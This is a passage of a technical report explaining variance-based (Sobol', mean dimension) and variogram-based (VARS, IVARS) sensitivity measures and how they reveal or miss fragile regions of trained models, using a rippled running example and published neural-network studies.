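# Variance-based and variogram-based sensitivity measures for finding fragile regions of trained models

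## A trained model as a response surface, and what makes part of it fragile

Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's output depends on its inputs. The system is usually a mathematical model run on a computer, such as a simulation of a river basin, but it can also be a model trained on data, such as a neural network or a random forest, since an analyst can run that repeatedly with different inputs too. Variance-based measures, of which the Sobol' indices are the best known, give the share of the output's variation that comes from each input. Variogram-based measures give how much the output typically changes when an input changes by a given distance. Both are averages, so they can look reassuring even if there is a small part of the input space where the slightest change in an input makes the output jump. Such a part is fragile, but searching for fragile parts requires a more precise definition.

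### Origins in simulation modelling

Sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistics of experiments. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) lists among its milestones Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s and the response surface methodology of the 1950s, in which researchers used a mathematical function to relate the settings of a process to its result and find the best settings. Once computers could run a simulation many times, researchers applied the same ideas to simulations. Ilya Sobol' published his decomposition of output variance in 1993, and Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta published the variogram framework in 2016. In a set of 16,513 documents from the Scopus database, Tarantola and colleagues found that use was concentrated in engineering and environmental science, with very little in finance or economics.

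Machine learning developed its own tools for explaining models, largely without drawing on this literature. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Position Paper* that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. They described the process as a chain of functions: one takes the training settings to an estimate of the model's error, another takes data and settings to a trained model, and another takes the trained model and some data to an explanation. In their account, every interpretation method measures how the output of one of these functions responds to one of its inputs. They also noted that the decomposition behind the Sobol' indices goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, and that machine-learning researchers later reinvented the approach as partial dependence, the average prediction as a function of one input.

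This claim about classification is hard to dispute but not very strong, because a definition wide enough for any study of inputs and outputs was bound to include the explanation of predictions. The practical part of the argument is stronger. Sensitivity analysts first decide what "important" means for their task and then choose a measure that suits it, whereas in machine learning, as Scholbeck and colleagues observed, the definition often follows from the choice of method. They also listed techniques that machine learning could adopt, including variograms (Gupta, one of the two inventors of the variogram framework, is a co-author). Some later work has borrowed in both directions. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) treats sensitivity analysis as a technique of explainable AI and covers both families, while *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering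 Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025), which cites the position paper, applies an explanation tool from machine learning to engineering.

### The model, its factors and their distribution

Sensitivity analysts usually call an input a factor. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, use the word broadly, for model parameters, boundary conditions and even choices of model structure. For a trained model, a factor is an input, a group of inputs or a controlled perturbation, such as a change in a photograph's brightness, that the analyst varies as a unit. The model is then a function $f$ that maps a list of factor values $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ to a single number. This description does not depend on how the model works inside. The output, as a function over the whole space of factors, forms a response surface. With two factors, the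 surface is a landscape whose map coordinates are the factors and whose height is the output.

Any average over the surface also needs a probability distribution over the inputs, which determines how much each point counts. Simulation modellers often sample each factor evenly and independently across a plausible range. This can go wrong for a trained model, because its inputs usually depend on one another. Sampling a credit model's inputs this way would produce twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment. The model would still return predictions for them, but Scholbeck and colleagues note that predictions in such areas do not reflect any data-generating process. Two analysts can therefore correctly compute different results from the same model if they use different input distributions.

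A small artificial model, which has no such difficulty, will serve as the running example:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\,\sin(20\pi x_2)$$

Both factors are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ wraps around, so a step past 1 re-enters at 0. The output rises steadily by 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. Along $x_2$ it goes up and down ten times, with a difference of only 0.2 between trough and crest.

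### Local and global sensitivity

Sensitivity at a single point has an agreed definition, the partial derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes as one factor moves and the others stay fixed. In the example, the derivative along $x_1$ is 1 everywhere, while the derivative along $x_2$ is $2\pi\cos(20\pi x_2)$, which ranges from about −6.3 to 6.3. An analyst who tested the model only at $x_2 = 0.025$, the top of the first crest, would get a derivative of zero and might conclude that $x_2$ has no effect. At $x_2 = 0$, the same test would make $x_2$ look about six times as influential as $x_1$. This dependence on the chosen point is the standard criticism of local analysis and the reason the field turned to global measures, which cover the whole input distribution.

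Razavi and Gupta (2015), in *What do we mean by sensitivity analysis?*, pointed out that sensitivity has no unique definition once the analysis extends beyond a single point. Each global method summarises a different property of the response surface, so two methods can rank the same factors in opposite orders even if neither contains a mistake.

The words "local" and "global" are also used to make two different distinctions. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term* distinguishes them by the size of the change, calling minuscule perturbations local and larger ones global. Scholbeck and colleagues distinguish them by place, with local analysis at one location in the input space and global analysis across all of it. Finding fragile regions requires examining moderate changes at a particular place, so "local" here has the second meaning, at one point, whatever the size of the change.

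### Importance and fragility

In the running example, $x_1$ is the more important factor because it can change the output by as much as 1, while $x_2$ can change it by at most 0.2. Yet a step of 0.05 in $x_1$ changes the output by only 0.05, while a step of the same size in $x_2$, from a crest to the next trough, changes it by 0.2. Knowing $x_1$ is therefore more useful for roughly predicting the output, but a small error in $x_2$ can change a prediction more than an equal error in $x_1$.

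Whether an input matters is thus a separate question from whether a small change in it moves the output a lot. Importance also has more than one meaning. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes methods that measure how the output responds to perturbing an input from methods that measure the input's value for making correct predictions. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) computes one index of each kind, a Sobol' index for the input's contribution to variability and a second index for how much predictive performance depends on having the input. The two can differ because a model may respond strongly to an input that does not improve its accuracy. Neither index shows where the model is fragile, since each gives one number per input for the whole space.

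*Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) criticizes the variogram framework, VARS (Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces), for lacking a clear definition of an important factor. This objection is strong if the aim is to rank factors, but much weaker if the aim is to find where small changes have large effects. Even then, anyone who calls a region fragile should be able to state exactly what they mean.

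### Local roughness and the fragile region

The definition starts from a comparison of two outputs. Take an input $x$, move it by a distance $h$ in a stated direction $u$, and run the model again. Local roughness is half the squared change:

$$r(x,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[f(x + h\,u) - f(x)\bigr]^2$$

The distance $h$ is the lag. The factor of one half follows the convention for variograms, and this report keeps it throughout. When there are several directions of interest, $r(x,h)$ can be the mean over them, but one steep direction among a hundred flat ones then has little effect on it. A fragile region is a set of inputs where $r(x,h)$, at a stated lag, exceeds a stated tolerance. Because roughness is half the squared change in output, a tolerance $t$ corresponds to an output change of $\sqrt{2t}$. For example, a tolerance of 0.005 allows changes of up to 0.1.

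Calling a region fragile is meaningless without both a lag and a tolerance, as the example shows. For steps along $x_2$ only, with a lag of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001, about 49 per cent of the input space is fragile. The fragile region consists of twenty narrow bands, one on each flank of each ripple, running the full length of $x_1$. Doubling the tolerance to 0.002 makes the region vanish, because no step of 0.01 changes the output enough. With the tolerance back at 0.001 and the lag increased to 0.05, the fragile share rises to about 86 per cent. At a lag of 0.1 it drops to zero, because each step spans one whole ripple and ends at the same output value where it began.

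That last result is an artefact of a perfectly regular ripple, which few trained models will have, but the dependence on step size is general. Razavi and colleagues warn that the results of derivative-based methods can depend profoundly on the size of the perturbation, and that analysts generally overlook this. The lag should come from the application, for instance from the known error of a sensor or the rounding of a form field. It also needs a unit, because a step of 0.01 isn't comparable between age in years and income in euros until the analyst has put both on a common scale, such as a share of each factor's range.

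High roughness can be correct, because some quantities change abruptly. A model that smoothed over a real threshold would be less fragile but less accurate.

### The choice of output

So far we have assumed that the model returns one number, as a regression model does. For a classifier, that number could be the probability of a class, the log-odds (also called the margin or logit, and equal to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is that probability), the final decision, or the loss, which scores the prediction against the correct answer. Each has a different response surface.

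Suppose that a small change in one input raises a two-class model's log-odds by exactly 1. The local roughness then depends on the output under study and on where the model started:

| Output | Log-odds from −0.5 to 0.5 | Log-odds from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0.030 | 0.000009 |
| Decision (1 if log-odds are at least 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss, correct class positive | 0.125 | 0.000009 |
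| Cross-entropy loss, correct class negative | 0.125 | 0.496 |

The two places are equally rough on the log-odds scale, but the first is over three thousand times rougher on the probability scale, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) flattens out only where the model is confident and right. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives this from the gradient of the loss, which contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The gradient of the log-odds does not contain this factor. The paper is about tracing predictions back to training data, but the factor arises at the model's output, so it affects sensitivity to inputs in the same way.

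The choice of output can also change the ranking of inputs. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied logit and probit models with two independent inputs. They computed Shapley values, which divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, for the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision. For some inputs, the choice of output changed the sign of a contribution and which input was most important. With both inputs at their means and a positive intercept, for example, each contributes nothing to the log-odds and a positive amount to the probability. The global importance of the inputs also depended on the output chosen. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports a similar change in the order of important inputs between log-odds and probability. Neither result concerns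 Sobol' indices or variograms directly, but both arise from the non-linear step from one output to the other, which affects any measure computed from outputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) accordingly requires all the methods in one comparison to explain the same scalar output.

The sensible default output is the quantity that someone acts on. If a lender accepts every applicant for whom the running example returns at least 0.5, the ripple can alter the decision only where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The decision itself is a poor output to search with, though, because it is flat everywhere except at the boundary and so doesn't show how near the boundary is. Log-odds are better for the search than probabilities because they keep changing where probabilities have gone flat, but they can flag places where a probability moves only from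 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. The tolerance has to change along with the output. A tolerance of 0.005 allows a shift of ten percentage points in a probability, but in log-odds it allows a shift of 0.1, which is about two and a half percentage points near even odds.

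## Variance-based indices and where output variation comes from

Once an analyst has chosen an output and an input distribution, the variance of the output, $V$, measures how much the model's predictions vary. Variance-based analysis divides $V$ among the factors. In the running example, $V$ is 0.0883, and almost all of it comes from $x_1$.

### Splitting the function into separate effects

The procedure first splits the function itself and only then takes variances. The constant $f_0$ is the average output over the whole input distribution. To get the effect of one factor on its own, hold it at some value, average the output over all the other factors and subtract $f_0$. Doing this for every value of $x_i$ gives a one-factor term, $f_i(x_i)$. For a pair of factors, hold both, average over the rest, then subtract the constant and the two one-factor terms. Whatever remains, $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$,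 is an interaction: the part of the pair's joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to. Continuing up to all $d$ factors at once recovers the function exactly:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{12\ldots d}(x_1,\ldots,x_d)$$

This is the Sobol' or functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. In the running example, $f_0$ is 0.5, $f_1$ is $x_1 - 0.5$, and $f_2$ is the ripple, $0.1\sin(20\pi x_2)$. The inputs do not interact, because the ripple has the same height at every value of $x_1$.

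If the factors are independent, the variances of the terms add up to $V$, because every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own factors. For example, if $x_2$ varies while $x_1$ is fixed, $f_1$ stays constant and $f_{12}$ averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The same holds for any two different terms, since at least one of them involves a factor that the other lacks. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The argument needs independence because $x_2$ must have the same distribution whatever the value of $x_1$. With dependent factors, an interaction's contribution can be negative, as *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes, and is then hard to interpret as a share of $V$.

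### First-order and total-order indices

The decomposition has $2^d - 1$ terms besides the constant. For a model with ten factors that is 1,023, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) point out in *sensobol*, which describes a software package for variance-based analysis. Analysts usually report just two numbers per factor, the first-order index $S_i$ and the total-order index $T_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\bigr)}{V}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\bigr]}{V}$$

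Here $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the factors except $x_i$.

To estimate $S_i$ from a scatterplot, an analyst can plot the output against $x_i$, divide the axis into narrow bins and take the mean output in each bin. The variance of those means, divided by $V$, is approximately $S_i$. $S_i$ is also the fraction by which $V$ would shrink, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of $x_i$. Puy and colleagues describe its main use as factor prioritization, which means deciding which uncertain input to determine first.

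To compute the total-order index $T_i$, the analyst instead fixes every factor except $x_i$, takes the variance of the output as $x_i$ varies, averages that variance over all settings of the other factors, and divides by $V$. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the quantity before division as the variance that would remain, on average, if every input except $x_i$ were known. $T_i$ includes every term of the decomposition that involves $x_i$, so it is never smaller than $S_i$. If $T_i$ is zero, the analyst can fix $x_i$ anywhere in its range without losing any output variance, which Puy and colleagues call factor fixing.

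The gap $T_i - S_i$ is the share of variance from interactions that involve $x_i$. It can be everything a factor has. Puy and colleagues illustrate this with the Ishigami function, a standard test case, which in the form that Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo used in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) is

$$f(x) = \bigl(1 + 0.1\,x_3^4\bigr)\sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2$$

with all three factors uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. A large $x_3$ raises the output when $\sin x_1$ is positive and lowers it by as much when $\sin x_1$ is negative. The two cancel on average, so $S_3$ is zero, but $T_3$ is about 0.24. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would discard a factor that is involved in a quarter of the variance.

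The gap between $S_i$ and $T_i$ also bears on the shape of a fragile region. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that the two indices are equal if and only if the function is the sum of a part that depends only on $x_i$ and a part that does not depend on $x_i$. When they are equal, the change from a step along $x_i$ depends only on where $x_i$ starts, so any fragile region for such steps extends across the full range of all the other factors. The twenty bands in the running example have this form. When the indices differ, the fragile region can also depend on the other factors.

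To see the difference, let the ripple grow with $x_1$, so that the function becomes $x_1 + 0.2\,x_1\sin(20\pi x_2)$. The ripple is then absent at $x_1 = 0$ and twice its old height at $x_1 = 1$.

| | Constant ripple | Ripple that grows with $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.0883 | 0.0900 |
| $S_1$ | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| $T_1$ | 0.943 | 0.944 |
| $S_2$ | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| $T_2$ | 0.057 | 0.074 |

For steps of 0.01 along $x_2$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the bands now begin at about $x_1 = 0.36$ and widen from there, instead of running the whole length of $x_1$. The gap of 0.019 between $T_2$ and $S_2$ is a sign of this kind of dependence on $x_1$, but it doesn't show where the bands begin.

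In both versions the ripple looks negligible, and in the original example learning $x_1$ would remove about 94 per cent of the variance. But if an analyst fixed $x_2$ because its total index was so small, the analysis would miss every fragile band in the model.

### Mean dimension and neural networks

Adding up all the total-order indices gives a measure of how far a model as a whole depends on interactions. A one-factor term counts towards one total index, a two-factor interaction towards two, and so on. The sum is therefore the average number of factors per term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance:

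$$\nu = \sum_i T_i = \sum_u |u|\,\frac{V_u}{V}$$

where $u$ runs over all non-empty sets of factors, $|u|$ is the number of factors in the set and $V_u$ is the variance of its term. This is the mean dimension. It is 1 if there are no interactions, as in the original running example, and it can be as high as $d$. For the Ishigami function it is 1.24.

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, computed the mean dimension for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They were mainly comparing sampling methods and used the network as a worked example. The small convolutional network was trained on 60,000 MNIST images and correctly classified 98.5 per cent of another 10,000. Each image has 784 pixels, so the full decomposition has more than $10^{236}$ terms, but the mean dimension can be computed from only 784 total indices.

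The decomposition requires independent inputs, but the pixels of a real image depend on each other. Hoyt and Owen therefore drew every pixel independently, using thirteen different distributions. One made each pixel black or white at random, and another gave it a random shade of grey. A third drew each pixel from the values it takes across all the images, and each of the other ten did the same using only the images of one digit.

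Hoyt and Owen examined the ten scores that the network computes for the ten digits, and the ten probabilities that the final softmax step computes from them. For the scores, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92 under all thirteen distributions. Interactions among a hundred or more pixels can therefore account for less than 1 per cent of the variance, since any larger share would push the mean dimension above 1.92. For the probabilities, most values were several times higher, from 2.8 to 36. Hoyt and Owen attribute the increase to the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and so turns sums into products, which can have a very high mean dimension. The choice between scores and probabilities, which also affects local roughness and the ranking of inputs, thus changes how much a network appears to rely on interactions.

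Two of the estimates were impossible, because the mean dimension can't exceed 784. For the probability of the digit 1, it came out at 936 with random black-and-white pixels and 4,109 with random greys. The calculation divides by the variance of this probability, which is very small on such images. Any Sobol' index has the same weakness when the output is nearly constant.

Hoyt and Owen got similar results for the scores under thirteen distributions, which they found reassuring. The agreement shows that the low values are not specific to one way of drawing pixels. But all thirteen distributions treat pixels as independent, which produces images that look like noise or at best a faint smear, so the results are weak evidence about how the network handles real digits.

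Having many inputs does not guarantee a low mean dimension either. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023) covers functions whose output depends only on the distance from a central point. For one family of these functions, the mean dimension approaches 1 as the number of inputs $d$ grows, but Gaussian functions can have any mean dimension between 1 and $d$.

To get closer to real data, Hahn and colleagues later studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They expressed each photograph as principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels, and replaced one component at a time with its value from another photograph. The output they analysed was the negative log-probability of the correct class.

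| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18 |

The mean dimension rose during training. Within the ResNet family it also rose with depth, from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, then levelled off, reaching 7.80 with 152. The comparisons between networks are probably more trustworthy than the values. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelated components are not strictly independent, and their layer-by-layer results for LeNet-5 include averages as low as 0.79, which is impossible for a true mean dimension.

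Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, returned to artificial inputs and linked mean dimension to robustness. They set every pixel to −1 or 1 at random and called the resulting measure the Boolean mean dimension. As they made networks wider, it peaked near the size at which a network can just fit all its training data, where the test error also peaked, and then fell. In one experiment, they trained two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST with a fifth of the training labels deliberately wrong. They then flipped the signs of randomly chosen pixels in correctly classified test images until the prediction changed. Predictions changed after the fewest flips in the networks with the highest Boolean mean dimension.

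The connection is close to being built in. The variance behind a total index can also be written as half the mean squared change in output when one factor takes a new random value and the others stay as they are:

$$T_i\,V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with a fresh draw of factor $i$. Mean dimension is thus the model's total response to changes in single factors, relative to its overall variance. It was still not obvious that a response measured on random black-and-white noise would track robustness on actual digits, and that is the useful part of the finding. Demyanenko and colleagues describe the test as one of adversarial attacks, but their flips were random, whereas an attacker would look for the worst pixels. The flip count was also an average over test images, so the result ranks whole networks and does not pick out the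 images that change most easily.

A low mean dimension is not a good goal in itself, because it does not reliably indicate a more accurate model. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the networks with higher mean dimensions made fewer errors, while in the experiments on width, a peak in mean dimension coincided with a peak in test error. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different outputs and input distributions, and one compared architectures while the other varied the size of a single architecture. Demyanenko and colleagues also report that very strong regularization (a penalty on large weights) lowered the Boolean mean dimension of their simplest model but made its predictions worse.

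*SPEX* (2025) reports that low-order terms also dominate in language models. It treats the output as a function of which words in a prompt are masked, and describes such functions in deep-learning models as sparse and of low degree, meaning that a few terms, each involving few inputs, account for most of the output.

### Skewed outputs and rare failures

A serious failure can account for only a small share of the output variance. Rare failures also make the output distribution highly skewed. Puy and colleagues mention, as a known limitation, that variance may be a poor proxy for uncertainty when the distribution is skewed in this way or has several peaks.

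We can add a third factor to the running example, also uniform from 0 to 1, and let the output drop by 1 whenever $x_3$ falls in a band of width 0.0001. The drop is as large as the whole effect of $x_1$, but it adds only 0.0001 to the variance, and both $S_3$ and $T_3$ are 0.001. By the usual standard of factor fixing, $x_3$ is irrelevant. Yet if the deployed model received a million inputs a day from this distribution, it would fail about a hundred times a day. The analyst might not find the band, because a random sample of 10,000 inputs misses it 37 per cent of the time. The same objection applies to the bound on large interactions in the digit classifier, since just under 1 per cent of the variance could easily include failures of this size.

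If the drop is 100 instead of 1, $S_3$ rises to 0.92 and $x_3$ appears to drive the model, although it makes no difference for 9,999 inputs in 10,000. Variance depends on both how often the output departs from its mean and the square of how far it departs, so a high index can come from frequent moderate changes or very rare extreme ones. A histogram of the outputs would help distinguish these cases if the sample contained any of the extreme values.

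When the analyst can define a failure, it helps to compute the indices for an output that records only whether a failure occurred. In the version with a drop of 1, the original output can go below −0.1 only inside the band. If the new output is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, $S_3$ rises from 0.001 to 0.90. The sample still has to include some failures, and the index still does not show where in the range of $x_3$ they lie.

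### The order of values along an axis

Even with common, moderate changes and a well-behaved output, a Sobol' index does not depend on the order of the output values along an input axis. Suppose we cut the $x_2$ axis of the running example into a thousand equal strips and shuffle them with their outputs. The model still produces each value as often as before, so $V$, $S_2$ and $T_2$ do not change, although the smooth ripple is now jagged. The same holds for interactions, because every term in the decomposition comes from averages along the axes, and an average does not depend on the order of its entries.

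For the same reason, $\sin t$ and $\sin 10t$ both have a variance of one half over the interval from 0 to $2\pi$. Replacing the ten waves in the running example with a single wave of the same height, $0.1\sin(2\pi x_2)$, leaves $S_2$ at 0.057. A step of 0.05 in $x_2$ could change the output by 0.2 with ten waves, but by at most 0.031 with one. With a thousand waves, a step of 0.0005 could change the output by 0.2, and $S_2$ would still be 0.057.

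*Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related example for simulations whose output is a curve, where the variance of each effect can change with the position $t$ along the curve. Two effects with variances $\sin t + 1$ and $\sin(10t) + 1$ both have an average variance of 1 over the interval from 0 to $2\pi$, so the average cannot distinguish them. Tan and colleagues therefore compute indices at each position as well as overall. Their positions lie along the output rather than in the input space, but averaging loses information in the same way.

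The difficulty does not arise for black-and-white pixels, since a pixel with two values has only one possible step. This may partly explain why the Boolean mean dimension tracked robustness to pixel flips so well. Age, income or a sensor reading can change by a little or a lot, and a total-order index averages over all those changes. In the running example, a new random value of $x_1$ is on average a third of the range away from the old one, and it lies within 0.01 of it only 2 per cent of the time.

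## Variogram-based measures and how far the output moves over a given distance

A variogram gives the average squared change in output separately for each distance between inputs, whereas a total-order index averages over steps of every size. A variogram can therefore distinguish an output that completes ten waves over an input's range from one that completes a single wave, which no Sobol' index can do.

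### From ore bodies to input spaces

Variograms come from geostatistics, the statistics of measurements taken at different places. In gold mining, for instance, rock samples from neighbouring drill holes usually have more similar gold content than samples from opposite ends of the site. To describe how quickly the similarity fades, a geostatistician takes all pairs of samples a given distance apart, squares the difference in gold content within each pair, and halves the average. Repeating this for other distances produces a curve, which helps to estimate the gold content between the drill holes. Georges Matheron defined the measure in 1963. Some authors call it a semivariogram and reserve "variogram" for the version without the halving, so published values can differ by a factor of two.

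Razavi and Gupta (2016), in *A new framework for comprehensive, robust, and efficient global sensitivity analysis*, applied the same calculation to computer models. Factor values replace map coordinates, and the model's output replaces gold content. In a mine, a metre north is comparable with a metre east, but factors rarely share a unit, so an analyst rescales every factor to run from 0 to 1 and computes a separate curve for each. These separate curves are easier to compute for a model than for a mine, because the analyst can run the model at any input and so change one factor while holding the others fixed.

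The result is the directional variogram:

$$\gamma_i(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction of factor $i$, and the mean covers every input from which a step of length $h$ stays within the factor's range. Thus $\gamma_i(h)$ is the local roughness for steps along $x_i$, averaged over the input space. It is in squared output units, so $\sqrt{2\gamma_i(h)}$, the typical (root-mean-square) change in output, is often easier to interpret.

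An analyst can estimate the curve by choosing a random input, running the model at equally spaced points along a line through it in the direction of $x_i$, and grouping pairs of points by distance. Razavi and Gupta's design, star sampling, draws one such line per factor through each of several random inputs. The standard method samples each factor uniformly, but the University of Saskatchewan's *Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS)* lists variants for correlated factors (G-VARS), existing data (D-VARS) and machine-learning models (X-VARS).

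Lags should not exceed half of a factor's range. Razavi and Gupta explain why in a patent application, *Methods and Systems for Determining Global Sensitivity of a Process* (2016). At a lag of 75 per cent of the range, every pair has one point in the lowest quarter and the other in the highest, so the middle half does not affect the result.

In the running example, a step of $h$ along $x_1$ always changes the output by exactly $h$. Along $x_2$, the change depends on where the step begins, but averaging the squared change over a full wave gives a simple formula. The two variograms are

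$$\gamma_1(h) = \frac{h^2}{2}, \qquad \gamma_2(h) = 0.005\,\bigl(1 - \cos 20\pi h\bigr)$$

| Lag | $\gamma_1$ | $\gamma_2$ | Typical change from $x_1$ | Typical change from $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00095 | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a lag of 0.05, the ripple's variogram is eight times that of $x_1$, although $x_2$ accounts for less than 6 per cent of the output variance. At lags of about 0.08 and above, $x_1$ has the higher variogram. The variogram also depends on the number of waves. With a single wave of the same height, $\gamma_2(0.05)$ would be 0.00024, about a fortieth of its value with ten waves.

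### Reading a variogram curve

The left end of the curve shows how the output responds to very small changes. On a smooth surface, halving a short step halves the change in output, so the variogram falls by a factor of four and the curve starts as a parabola. Jumps do not shrink with the step. Suppose the output jumps by 1 at a single value of some factor. About 1 per cent of steps of length 0.01 will cross that value, and each of those changes the output by 1, so the variogram is about 0.005. The steady rise along $x_1$ also totals 1 but gives a variogram of only 0.00005 at this lag. A decision tree's output consists entirely of flat pieces and jumps, so its variogram starts as a straight line.

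For this reason, short lags can help with rare failures. In the version of the running example where the output drops by 1 in a band of width 0.0001, the third factor has a total-order index of 0.001, compared with about 0.94 for $x_1$. But at a lag of 0.01, its variogram is 0.0001, twice that of $x_1$. It is still hard to hit the band with a random sample, and a sample that misses it gives a variogram of exactly zero for the third factor.

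A variogram can also start above zero if the model's output is partly random, as when a language model samples its words, because two runs on the same input can then differ. Geostatisticians use the term "nugget" for the height that remains as the lag shrinks toward zero.

Further to the right, many curves level off, because beyond some distance the outputs at the two ends of a step are no more alike than those of two random points. That distance gives the typical width of the surface's features. If we cut the $x_2$ axis into a thousand strips and shuffle them, as in the earlier discussion of Sobol' indices, the variogram rises to about 0.005 within the width of one strip, 0.001, and stays there. The intact ripple has the same total variance, but its variogram reaches that height only at twenty-five times the distance.

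Repeated rises and falls in a variogram indicate that the surface itself has repeated peaks and troughs, and the lag at which the curve returns to its minimum is the distance from one peak to the next. Spatial statisticians call this the hole effect. Because $\gamma_i$ is an average over the whole input space, it shows the pattern only if the peaks repeat at similar distances nearly everywhere, and irregularly spaced peaks blur into a plateau.

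The curve for $x_1$ never levels off within the permitted lags. A variogram that keeps rising usually indicates a trend, because a trend makes the outputs at two points differ more as the distance between the points grows.

### Integrating over a range of lags

A whole curve per factor is awkward to tabulate, so Razavi and Gupta proposed adding up the area under it. The integrated variogram from lag zero to lag $H$ is

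$$\Gamma_i(H) = \int_0^H \gamma_i(h)\,dh$$

They named this quantity IVARS, short for integrated variogram across a range of scales, and suggested computing it for $H$ equal to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the factor's range. For the running example this gives:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IVARS-10 | 0.00017 | 0.0005 |
| IVARS-30 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 |
| IVARS-50 | 0.0208 | 0.0025 |
| Total-order index | 0.943 | 0.057 |

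$x_2$ is three times as influential as $x_1$ under IVARS-10, but $x_1$ is more than eight times as influential as $x_2$ under IVARS-50. The order reverses when $H$ is about 18 per cent of the range.

Such reversals also occur in models of real systems. The patent application describes HYMOD, a five-parameter model that predicts river flow from rainfall, applied to the Leaf River in Mississippi. The output was a score for how well predicted flow matched measured flow. For lags up to about 0.1, the parameter for the catchment's maximum water storage had a higher variogram than the parameter for how long water stays in the fast-draining reservoirs. At longer lags the order reversed, so IVARS-10 and IVARS-50 ranked different parameters first. In a 45-parameter land-surface model, most variograms crossed at least one other.

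Dividing the IVARS value $\Gamma_i(H)$ by $H$ gives the average of $\gamma_i(h)$ for $h$ drawn uniformly from 0 to $H$. This is half the mean squared change in output for a step of unknown length up to $H$. The longest steps can dominate this average. For $x_1$, lags between 0.25 and 0.5 contribute seven-eighths of the IVARS-50 value, so that value contains very little information about small perturbations.

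IVARS-50 gives little weight to fine ripples, and Razavi and Gupta consider this an advantage. They developed the method for environmental models, where such roughness is often a numerical artefact that an analyst would want to ignore. In a deployed model, a ripple of the same size changes predictions whatever its cause, so a search for fragile regions should favour short lags.

Measuring variation at short lags also requires closely spaced points. In Razavi and Gupta's six-factor test function, two factors were nearly identical, except that one had a small ripple with a wavelength of 0.021. With points 0.1 apart, IVARS-10 put these two factors in the wrong order in almost half of 500 trials, because no two points were close enough to capture the ripple properly. In the running example, the same spacing would make $x_2$ appear to have no effect, because $\gamma_2$ is zero at every multiple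 of 0.1. Many of the published applications surveyed in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* used a spacing of exactly 0.1.

### The covariogram, VARS-TO and stationarity

The covariogram measures how similar outputs remain as the distance between inputs grows. Fix every factor except $x_i$, so that the remaining inputs form a line, and take the covariance between the outputs at points $h$ apart on that line. Averaging over all such lines gives $C_i(h)$. At lag zero this is the average variance along a line, which is the total-order index $T_i$ multiplied by the output variance $V$. As the lag increases, the outputs usually become less alike, so the covariogram falls while the variogram rises. Under the assumptions described below, their sum stays constant, which leads to the framework's own total-order quantity, VARS-TO. Razavi (2018), in *A Toolbox for Comprehensive,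 Efficient, and Robust Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis*, gives a formula equivalent to

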